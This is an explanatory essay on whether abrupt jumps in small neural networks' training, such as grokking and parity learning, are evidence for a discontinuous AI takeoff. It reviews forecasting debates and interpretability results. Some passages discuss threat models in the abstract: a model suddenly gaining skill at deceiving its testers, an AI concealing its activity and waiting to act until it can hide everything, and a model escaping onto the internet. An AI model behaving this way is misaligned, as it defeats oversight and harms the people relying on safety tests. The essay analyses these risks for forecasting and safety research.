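# Whether phase transitions in small neural networks are evidence about a discontinuous AI takeoff

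## What is a phase transition in training, and what would a discontinuous takeoff be?

In machine learning, a phase transition is an abrupt improvement in a neural network's performance after a long stretch of training in which it barely changed. Researchers have recorded many such transitions, often in networks small enough to study in detail. The term "takeoff" comes from AI forecasting, where it means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, or from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. A takeoff would be discontinuous if AI's capabilities jumped well above their earlier trend.

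Some forecasters treat jumps in small networks during training as evidence that AI progress as a whole could jump. Others respond that a single training run is a poor model of how a technology develops. The two sides often mean different things by "sudden", so this section defines the terms first.

### A small network learning to add

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights are learned rather than written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training algorithms adjust them when the network makes mistakes. Most leading AI systems use a kind of network called a transformer. Its distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that computes how much each position in a text should draw on each of the other positions available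 to it.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained about the smallest transformer possible, with one layer and one attention head (a single copy of the attention mechanism). The network is given sixteen numbers between 1 and 16 and trained to output another sixteen. The first output should equal the first input. Each later output should be the remainder when the sum of the input in the same position and the one before it is divided by 17. If the inputs begin 5, 9, 14, the correct outputs begin 5, 14, 6, because 5 + 9 = 14 and 9 + 14 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 6.

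For each output, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer. The loss, the number that training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over many cases. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 17 possible answers has a loss of ln 17, about 2.83. One that puts 90% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.11. In each training step, researchers run a batch of examples (256 in this experiment), compute the loss, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. They normally keep some examples out of training as test data, to check whether the network has learned the rule or only memorised the answers. Gopalani and Hu drew a fresh batch at every step, so training loss and test loss were practically the same and memorising could not help.

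The loss fell at first, then barely moved between about step 50 and step 150. During this plateau, the network could copy the first number, which was the easy part, but it tended to repeat a single number for the rest. Then the loss dropped rapidly to its best value and accuracy rose sharply. Attention changed more gradually, with the share on the relevant inputs rising from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, partly during the plateau. When the researchers multiplied the attention on the relevant inputs by ten from the first step, the network learned the task sooner.

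In an "abrupt transition", accuracy plotted against training steps traces an S, with a plateau, a fast improvement and a levelling off. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t is the training step, t₀ the midpoint and k the steepness. The climb from 10% to 90% of the rise takes about 4.4/k steps, so abruptness is a matter of degree, and only an infinite k gives an instantaneous jump. Physicists use "phase transition" more strictly, for a change that becomes a mathematical discontinuity or singularity as the system grows without limit.

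A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, fitted across many training runs to relate the loss to the size of the network, the amount of data or the computing power ("compute") used in training. For example, if the reducible part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of what remains. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues in which such trends held smoothly over six orders of magnitude. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

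### Speed and continuity

Writers on takeoff use different start and end points to measure how long it lasts. According to the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed takeoffs as fast if they last minutes to days, moderate if they last months or years, and slow if they last decades or centuries. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years.

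These all measure speed, which is separate from continuity. The blogger Scott Alexander uses Mount Everest to illustrate the difference in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his review of Davidson's report. The mountain's face is very steep but continuous, because each point is only a little higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent, and continuity as whether people would have expected the next system from earlier trends. All four combinations are possible. For example, a slow takeoff could include a few unforeseen leaps, and a very fast one could follow a curve forecasters had predicted.

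People have held such mixed positions. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, classifies the best-known positions. In its classification, the economist Robin Hanson expects no discontinuity but does expect an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects both a discontinuity and an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects the explosion without the discontinuity. The piece defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump relative to the previous trend, which need not be discontinuous in the mathematical sense.

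*Modelling Continuous Progress* makes that looseness precise with a model in which AI's ability to improve itself switches on along a logistic curve centred on the intelligence level of AGI. One parameter sets the curve's steepness. An infinite value gives a discontinuous step, and any finite value gives continuous progress, which can still be very steep. The same curve describes an abrupt transition in training, with training steps on the horizontal axis instead of intelligence. But the shared shape alone gives no reason to infer a steep curve for self-improvement from a steep one in training.

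The word "slow" has caused much confusion because Christiano used it to describe a smooth takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time than a discontinuous one.

### Two ways to measure a takeoff

Under a test Christiano proposed in 2018, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The slower doubling has to finish first, or the test would be trivial, since any four years that include a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that Christiano expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and that world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is annual growth of just under 3%, compared with about 19%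 during a four-year doubling and 100% during a one-year doubling.

A takeoff can count as slow under this test and still be startling. Suppose output grows hyperbolically, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The doublings take four years, two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes eight years. The curve has no break, and the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this takeoff passes the test. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such trends "continuous, but fast". It says a discontinuity requires a step in capability or in its rate of change, whereas a fast takeoff requires only a single growth process that is fast enough.

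Smooth progress can also fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises this objection by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary part stays at 100 while the AI part starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold every year. Total output in successive years is then 100.1, 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. The AI part never departs from its trend, yet total output has risen by only about an eighth when the first one-year doubling begins. The test is a good guide to how much economic upheaval would come before the most extreme growth, but it can mislead as a test of whether the technology itself progresses continuously.

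AI Impacts built its measure for continuity alone. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that one advance skips. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the arithmetic for a steady trend:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly progress − years elapsed

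Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of at least ten years "moderate" or "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It calls a jump "robust" when a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, because a surprising point in sparse or noisy data is weak evidence of a real jump. The group has applied this method to many historical technologies.

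These thresholds are hard to reach in a fast-moving field. AI Impacts found that computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by the equivalent of a little over five years of progress, which falls short of the lower threshold. According to figures cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a ten-year jump would require a run about a million times the size of the last. The size of a jump in years also depends on which quantity the researcher picks and how they extrapolate it. The method excludes cases in which a quantity rises from zero for the first time, because any increase would equal infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate of zero. Many abrupt transitions in training look like this if the graph shows only accuracy at one narrow task.

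### One capability on three axes

A jump is defined relative to a horizontal axis, and people in this debate use three: training time, which counts steps within one run; scale, which compares finished runs of different sizes; and calendar time, which orders successive systems by date. A hypothetical example shows how the same facts look on each axis. A developer trains four models, each for 100,000 steps over fifty days, and tests whether they can convert dates from one calendar to another.

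| Model | Weights | Release | Skill appears at | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | January 2023 | never | 2% |
| B | 4 billion | January 2024 | never | 2% |
| C | 16 billion | January 2025 | steps 70,000–74,000 | 95% |
| D | 64 billion | January 2026 | steps 30,000–34,000 | 97% |

On the training-time axis, model C has an abrupt transition that lasts two days. On the scale axis, there is a jump between 4 and 16 billion weights, though it may be partly due to luck. If the developer had trained ten copies at each size from different random starting weights, perhaps none would have learned the skill at the smallest size, three at the next, nine at the next and all ten at the largest. Average accuracy would then have climbed from 2% through 30% and 86% to 97%. On the calendar axis, the developer's customers see nothing for two years and then a nearly perfect tool. But if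 a rival had reached 40% in July 2024 by connecting an older model to a calendar program, the best score available to the public would have gone from 2% to 40% to 95%, and the two-day transition in model C's training would not have been visible on the graph.

Real models behave much like this on the first two axes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with weights saved at many points in training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starts for each. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the right answer was 9. The probability the model gave the right answer stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned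 the task in 143,000 steps, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. So an individual run either has the skill or lacks it, but larger models are more likely to have it. The experiment has no calendar axis, so anyone arguing about takeoff has to get one from another source.

### Warning time and the reach of safety tests

People care about continuity largely because it affects safety work. As Alexander puts the case in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if progress is gradual, people will clearly see that something transformative is happening before the situation becomes desperate, and researchers can test AI systems slightly below human level and see how they respond. If progress jumped suddenly, researchers would need to have safety methods ready beforehand, without developing them through trial and error.

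In *takes on takeoff*, alignment researcher Leo Gao puts more weight on the worry that techniques for keeping a system's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions may work before a discontinuity but fail after it, because something about the system has changed in kind. Earlier successes would then make people overconfident. Some proposed methods also rely on AI systems supervising slightly smarter ones, and a big enough jump would make the new system much smarter than its supervisor.

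Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explicitly relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. This would let the company test its safety methods on each generation of AI and correct them before the next. The assumption deliberately leaves out calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, capability could jump in a short time while still growing smoothly relative to research effort. Continuity therefore does more to preserve step-by-step testing than to preserve the time people have for it, unless AI speeds up the safety work too.

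The plan can tolerate some surprises if they are rare, are confined to a narrow capability, and do not take a model from complete incapacity to reliable performance in one step. According to the plan, a model's other weaknesses would still limit what it could do in the world after a narrow jump. Gopalani and Hu's network went from failing at nearly all of its task to solving it within a single run, but it gained only a way to add neighbouring numbers.

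## Who has argued from training jumps to a takeoff jump, and how does the argument run?

A network that suddenly learns to add neighbouring numbers changes nothing in the world, so anyone who argues from such networks to a discontinuous takeoff has to make several further claims. The writers who draw the connection usually state one or two of these claims and leave the rest implicit. In full, the argument has five steps:

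1. Small networks acquire skills abruptly during training.
2. Large models acquire skills abruptly too.
3. The jumps do not average out when a model learns many skills, so its general capability also jumps.
4. A jump during training, or between smaller and larger models, becomes a jump between successive AI systems.
5. A jump between successive systems produces a jump in AI's effects on the world.

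Each step could be true while the next is false. If a reader is certain of step 1 and gives each of the four later steps an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The reader's probability of a discontinuous takeoff could be higher, because one could also come from a new invention or from AI that improves itself.

Jumps in small networks are evidence for a discontinuous takeoff only if they are less likely in a world where takeoff will be smooth. Someone who thinks a large model's smooth progress is the sum of thousands of small jumps also expects to see jumps in small networks. If both sides would have given a 90% chance of seeing them, seeing them should not change either side's view, and the disagreement is over the later steps of the argument.

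### An argument from lumpy learning

In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later begins to get unseen examples right. The post *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* cites grokking in arguing directly for an abrupt takeoff. Its first premise is that the ability to generalise is "lumpy", meaning that a small input sometimes produces a lot of progress and a large input sometimes produces little. Its second is that takeoff begins once machines can generalise well enough. If both are true, researchers could start a takeoff by adding something small.

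The author argues that learning within a domain is lumpy, meaning that it jumps when the learner forms a powerful new abstraction. The evidence offered is people's "aha" moments, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and the grokking paper. The author then treats the design of a mind's architecture as one more domain, which should be lumpy for the same reason. A better architectural component would help in every other domain at once, so a jump there would be a jump in general ability. The author cites the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that such components exist and that crossing a threshold matters.

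Grokking supports only the first part of this argument. In a grokking experiment, the architecture stays fixed while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights. New architectures come from researchers, who try designs and copy one another's successes. Both processes are kinds of search, but a jump in one is weak evidence of a jump in the other. The post is also tentative in places. Its author wrote it quickly and admits having trouble explaining how AlphaGo Zero is relevant, and the reference to grokking was unclear until commenters asked about it.

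One commenter rejected most of the evidence, arguing that grokking looks more sudden than it is because the original graphs have a logarithmic axis, and that the jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, come mostly from how researchers score the answers. The commenter also offered another explanation for humans' lead over other animals. An animal's brain takes billions of learning steps for each step that evolution takes, but what it learned is lost when the animal dies. Human culture let learning build up across generations, so people could pull far ahead even if a slightly more general brain brought no huge benefit.

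The author was "probably convinced" by this last point and unsure about the other two. That concession weakens the argument more than the dispute about graph axes does, because the comparison with chimpanzees was the main support for everything beyond step 1.

### From toy tasks to large models

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, worked out how a small transformer that had grokked adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. He thinks grokking itself is probably irrelevant to large models. Grokking happens when a network trains repeatedly on a limited set of examples, whereas models like GPT-3 train on so much text that they rarely encounter the same piece twice.

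Nanda takes abrupt transitions more seriously. They appeared in several of the small tasks even when the network had plenty of data, and he suspects they occur whenever a network forms a circuit, a group of parts that together carry out one computation. If he is right, large models would go through them all the time, as step 2 requires.

Some of those circuits might underlie dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people. A developer who tests a model throughout training hopes to catch clumsy attempts at deception before the model becomes good at it. The tests would be much less useful if a model could go quickly from never attempting deception to superhuman skill at it. Nanda called this possibility "highly speculative", because a capability like deception may depend on many circuits and so develop gradually. Nanda also explains the smooth loss curves of large models as sums of many small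 transitions, which is a reason to doubt step 3. So Nanda asserts step 1 and argues for step 2, but raises a jump in a dangerous capability only as a possibility. Nanda admitted doing the project because the puzzle was irresistible, and thinking about its relevance to safety afterwards.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, drew a broader lesson in the 2022 essay "Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different". Steinhardt starts from the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that more of something can behave in a new way. The essay uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" for the sharp cases. It gives four main examples from AI:

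| Change | Rough date | What had grown |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from data became a practical approach to AI | 1995 | Affordable storage |
| Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods | 2015 | Affordable compute and data |
| Language models began to do tasks from a few examples in the prompt | 2020 | Size of the model and its training data |
| Small networks grokked | 2021 | Number of steps in one training run |

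Storage is the slowest example of the pattern. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dated from 1949. Language models are a much sharper example. GPT-3-type models with 100 million weights scored 5 points on one translation test, while those with 400 million scored 25. A higher score means a closer match to human translations.

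The gaps between the four dates are about twenty years, five years and one year. Steinhardt inferred that trends will break more and more often, and that forecasters should not rely on extrapolation alone. In the comments, Steinhardt said that machine learning usually relies on 95% empirical evidence and 5% philosophical argument, and recommended something closer to half and half.

The shrinking gaps are weak evidence. Steinhardt acknowledged that the list probably reflects selection bias and a bias towards recent events. The events also differ enormously in size. Cheap storage helped to change how a whole field worked, while grokking changed the test scores of some small networks. Putting them on one timeline assumes that a jump within a training run is the same kind of event as a turning point in the history of the technology, which is what anyone making the argument has to show at step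 4. Steinhardt concludes that new and surprising abilities will keep appearing as systems grow, but does not predict a discontinuous takeoff.

### One skill that holds back the others

The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the methods that kept its behaviour in line with human intentions stop working. In 2022 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues broke the scenario into separate claims. Claim 1 is that capabilities will generalise to many domains, and claim 1b is that this will happen "in a discrete phase transition (rather than continuously)". They mark 1b as optional because the scenario does not depend on it, though it would make the situation more dangerous. They were describing a threat model that others had proposed, so listing the claim does not commit them to it.

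Their mechanism for 1b differs from grokking. A system might improve steadily at many skills while one missing skill holds all of them back. When it acquires that skill, everything it had already learned becomes much more useful.

This could supply step 3, the claim that jumps do not average out. Suppose a model's success rate at each of twenty jobs is its skill at that job multiplied by its skill at planning. If its job skills are all 0.9 and planning rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its success rate rises from 9% to 81% at every job. If planning is already at 0.9 and only one job skill rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its average success rate rises by just 3.6 percentage points. So whether general capability jumps depends on which skill jumps. An experiment in which a small network learns a single task cannot show whether large models have a skill that every job depends on, like planning in this example.

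### GPT-3 and the Penn Treebank

In a debate transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky attacked Christiano's case for gradual takeoff, and the two then tried to find predictions they disagreed about. In late 2021, commenters on the transcript argued over whether AI progress had been smooth, using GPT-3 as the test case. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT-2, and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

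Matthew Barnett, a commenter who wrote many questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a graph of language models' results on the Penn Treebank, a long-used benchmark of English text. The usual score is perplexity, e raised to the average loss per word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Barnett estimated that GPT-3 was ahead of the earlier trend by one or two years of ordinary progress, far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. He attributed much of the excitement to OpenAI's good "marketing", but later took the word back.

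The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that OpenAI had done little more than release a paper, which many early readers found disappointing. In Gwern's view, GPT-3 mattered for two reasons that the graph did not capture. One was that the trend had continued, when many people had expected bigger models to stop bringing gains. Progress is a series of S-shaped curves, each from a different advance, and it stops if the next advance fails to arrive.

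Gwern's other reason bears directly on takeoff. In the comment, as quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Gwern argues that scores in bits per character, another way of expressing the loss, don't make it obvious that a model at 0.80 will be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. Gwern then imagines interviewing a forecaster who has only the trend line. The forecaster can always extend the line, but cannot say at what score a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, how large a model must be before it can learn from a few examples, or how much money the next improvement will earn.

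Barnett answered that competent observers in 2018, extrapolating from the charts, would have expected similar results within about two years of when they came. Gwern asked who these observers were, and whether anyone in 2018 had said which abilities would appear at which size. Barnett knew of nobody, but called this a much more specific question than whether the measured trend would hold. Barnett also found it suspicious that what had supposedly jumped was so hard to measure, and asked for evidence that the abilities themselves had broken with earlier progress. The request was fair, because an ability that nobody forecast may still have grown steadily from one system to the next, and Gwern's questions show mainly that people had failed to forecast. Another reply in the thread pointed to a Google chatbot paper in which human ratings of the answers rose nearly linearly as perplexity fell.

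The commenter Vaniver used ratings of Go programs to explain how a steady trend and a sudden change can both be real. Suppose a program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rises by 200 points a year and starts 400 points below a human professional's. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The program's expected score in successive years is then 9%, 24%, 50%, 76% and 91%. Someone who knows both the trend and the professional's rating can predict when the program will start to win. Forecasters looking at GPT-3 knew the trend but not what score a model needed before customers would pay for it. Barnett replied that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and that this alone does not make a product unusual.

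Edouard Harris, another commenter in the thread under Yudkowsky and Christiano, gave a reason to believe step 4, that a jump with scale can become a jump between successive systems. Developers make their models much larger each time, so a single increase can move a model far up the S-shaped curve for a particular ability. Harris thought this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic, and feared it could happen with a catastrophic ability.

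The strength of this argument depends on how much training compute grows from one model to the next. Suppose an ability goes from 10% to 90% as compute grows fourfold, and each new model uses a hundred times the compute of the last. If the rise is equally likely to fall anywhere between two models, the chance that some model falls within it is log 4 / log 100, or about 30%. In the other 70% of cases, people see a jump from a model that nearly always fails to one that nearly always succeeds. If each model used only 1.6 times the compute of the last, about three models would fall within the rise, and people would see a series of warnings instead.

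Yudkowsky sided with Gwern and compared the gradualist position to a shell game. He said its defenders point to a smooth line underneath an abrupt change, then tell everyone to expect gradual changes on the surface. He accepted that a smooth line would probably exist even as the world ended. But he argued that people could have used it to predict the important thresholds if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets, and they have seen it happen only once.

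Christiano called this "totally bogus". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he was happy to make gradualist predictions about the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its performance on any existing benchmark. He said that if Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures, Yudkowsky should propose better ones. Christiano also said that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky objected that such claims count for little unless people make them beforehand, and gave Dario Amodei, who had worked on the GPT models at OpenAI, some credit for having done so.

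Each side was right about a different quantity. Penn Treebank perplexity had improved fairly smoothly, and nobody knew how to convert it into a list of abilities. Gwern even suggested that the curve was smooth because hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs averaged out in overall prediction, much as Nanda later proposed for circuits. The two sides still disagreed about whether overall prediction is a good guide to the abilities that would matter in a takeoff.

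### Can a gradual measure explain away a jump?

A similar disagreement arose over Barak and Edelman’s essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, which claims that scaling laws may limit how well an AI system can perform with a given amount of data and compute. A commenter was sympathetic to the idea that some measure of progress is always continuous, but denied that this made the rest of a model's performance continuous.

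The commenter took an example from the two researchers' own earlier work on parity, the task of deciding whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In small networks learning this task, some internal quantities improve smoothly while accuracy stays low and then shoots up. The commenter argued that the smooth quantities do not "explain away" the rise in accuracy, which is still sharp for anyone who uses the network. The commenter added that GPT-3 had followed the same trend in loss as GPT-2, yet probably nobody would have predicted its new abilities.

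One of the essay's authors agreed that sharp improvements sometimes happen, but replied that graphs of these jumps usually plot model size on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a short distance along it can represent a very expensive increase in size. The author added that the essay's claim was about how much software could improve without more compute or data, whatever the shape of the curve. The commenter accepted the point about the axis.

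The amount of compute a jump requires matters for step 4. If a model needs ten times the compute to gain an ability, its developer has to find the money and chips first, and an AI system could not make the same jump overnight by rewriting its own code. This gives people some warning that a much larger model is coming, but no warning of what it will be able to do.

A gradual internal measure could give them that second kind of warning, but only if they know what to measure. Nanda had already worked out from a finished network how the addition circuit worked, and so could follow its slow growth. Anyone watching for deception this way would need to know what the relevant circuits look like before a model has them.

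### From better systems to a changed world

Yudkowsky argues for step 5, that a jump between systems becomes a jump in effects, without relying on training curves. Christiano had argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the world almost as much. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky calls this invalid, because a system can share 95% of its successor's technology and have far less than 10% of its impact. DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 both predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 did so well enough to begin replacing other methods. Similarly, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

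If such thresholds exist, effects on the world could jump while capability improves smoothly. So someone could reject the first four steps and still expect an abrupt takeoff, even without counting feedback from AI that improves itself.

Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change to their brains could bring a huge gain in both. He argues that AI companies do try to make their products useful, and would already have made any simple change that made a product ten times better. He attributes apparent exceptions such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a lack of earlier investment, and expects fewer of them as more money enters the field.

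Christiano has limited confidence in this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his probability of a fast takeoff as about one in three. In a related comment thread, he put it at about 30%, using the test based on doublings of world output, and gave 10–20% to the kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines. He had meant the doublings test to require something faster than any historical precedent. When a commenter noted that AI Impacts had found two possible precedents around the time of the agricultural revolution, Christiano accepted the correction but doubted the underlying estimates.

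Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a question on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano first said 4%, and later settled on 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the contest's hardest problem. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. Their models had solved five of the six problems but not the hardest. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast but is only slight evidence for a discontinuous takeoff, because a steady trend steeper than Christiano expected would have led to the same medals.

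## What happens in grokking and double descent?

Step 1 of the argument is that small networks acquire skills abruptly during training, and grokking is the best-known evidence for it. Accuracy does jump in a grokking network, but only under fairly narrow conditions, and the part of the network responsible for the jump grows slowly for a long time beforehand. Double descent often comes up alongside grokking, but it is much weaker evidence because it is a peak in a network's error.

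### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic results, such as a times table with gaps. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols themselves showed that 7 comes after 6.

Their most famous run used division modulo 97, which undoes multiplication modulo 97. For example, 5 divided by 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to approach 100%.

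The complaint that a logarithmic axis makes grokking look more sudden than it is applies to their graph of this run. On a linear axis, the climb would fill about nine-tenths of the graph. So this run is much better evidence that a network can learn a rule very late than that it can learn one very fast.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. For networks learning to combine rearrangements of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table made the median run take 40–50% longer to generalise. If that rate held over five points, the delay would be five to eight times as long. The networks did not generalise on one of the operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

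### Addition on a circle

The best account of what happens during the delay comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studies a network trained on addition modulo 113. The network was a transformer with a single layer of four attention heads and 512 simple units. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, and each epoch was a single step that used all of the training pairs.

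The researchers also used weight decay, which here shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step, so a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would halve about every 690 steps. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, a group of techniques that push a network towards simpler solutions. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

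By then the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. The circle works like a clock face with 113 marks, spaced 360/113 ≈ 3.19 degrees apart. Adding two numbers means turning by one angle and then by the other, and going past the top subtracts 113. For 60 and 70, the turns are 191.2 and 223.0 degrees, which total 414.2. Subtracting a full turn leaves 54.2 degrees, the position of 17, which is the remainder when 130 is divided by 113.

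The network cannot turn a clock hand, but it can store the sine and cosine of each angle and combine them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 60 and 70 this gives (−0.981)(−0.731) − (−0.193)(−0.682) ≈ 0.586, which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer scores 1, because that angle is zero, and every other answer scores lower.

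One such clock would barely separate neighbouring answers, since 17 would score 1 and 18 would score 0.998. The network instead used five clocks at once, on which adding 1 moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. The researchers call these numbers the key frequencies. If the five scores count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 18 gets about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the trained network. When they removed the directions that carried the five key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. When they removed everything else from the output, the loss fell by 70%. These results make it hard to argue that the researchers merely read the clocks into the weights.

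### Slow growth before the jump

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for its first traces earlier in training. Their main tool was excluded loss, the loss on the training pairs after deleting the five key frequencies from the network's outputs. This deletion does little harm to a network that has only memorised its answers, because memorised answers are spread across many frequencies, but a network that relies on the clocks will do much worse. A rise in excluded loss therefore means that the network has started to use the general method, even for pairs it had already memorised.

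| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays low | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | levels off | drops suddenly |

The addition circuit thus grew for about 8,000 epochs without any improvement in test loss. The loss then fell suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised solution. The circuit could fit the training data with smaller weights, so keeping the memorised solution only added to the weight penalty.

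A simple calculation shows how a circuit can exist for so long without improving accuracy. Suppose the circuit raises the score of the right answer, while the memorised part adds random noise to the scores of all 113 answers. If the circuit's contribution is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times the typical size of the noise, accuracy is about 1%, 8%, 31%, 66% or 91% respectively. If the ratio starts at 1, and the circuit then doubles in strength while cleanup halves the noise, the ratio rises to 4 and accuracy rises from about 8% to 91%.

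Excluded loss is of little use as a warning because calculating it requires the key frequencies of the finished network, which differ from run to run. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starts, each ended up with its own set of three or four frequencies. All five networks had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, which the researchers had no general way to predict.

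### Learning parity

Slow growth and sudden success also appear together in parity, the task of telling whether a string of binary digits has an odd or even number of 1s. Here, researchers can prove part of the explanation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) used a harder version in which only a few of the digits count and the network has to learn which.

If only three of 50 digits count, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A learner that has found two of the right digits but picked a wrong third still guesses correctly exactly half the time, the same as tossing a coin. If the network searched at random until it found the right set, the jump would come without any earlier progress towards it.

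Barak and colleagues found strong evidence against the idea that training is a random search. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, so a few runs should succeed early. In a million runs of one small network, none did. How long a run took depended mostly on its starting weights and hardly at all on which training examples were drawn. Beyond a certain size, making the network wider also stopped speeding up training, although a wider network would in effect be running more searches at once.

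Each update moves the weights for the relevant digits slightly further than the other weights. In the experiments, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value grew steadily while accuracy was still near 50%.

The researchers worked out the timing exactly for an idealised network. Each weight that matters grows at a rate equal to the product of the other weights that matter. If there are three, all equal to w, then each grows at the rate w². Starting from 0.01, w takes 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and only nine more to reach 1. The network's output depends on the product of all three weights, which goes from one millionth to one thousandth in the first 90 units and from one thousandth to 1 in the last nine. The researchers proved that, with at least three relevant digits, this kind of network spends nearly all its training time at an error of 49% or more, and that the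 fraction approaches 100% as the number of digits grows.

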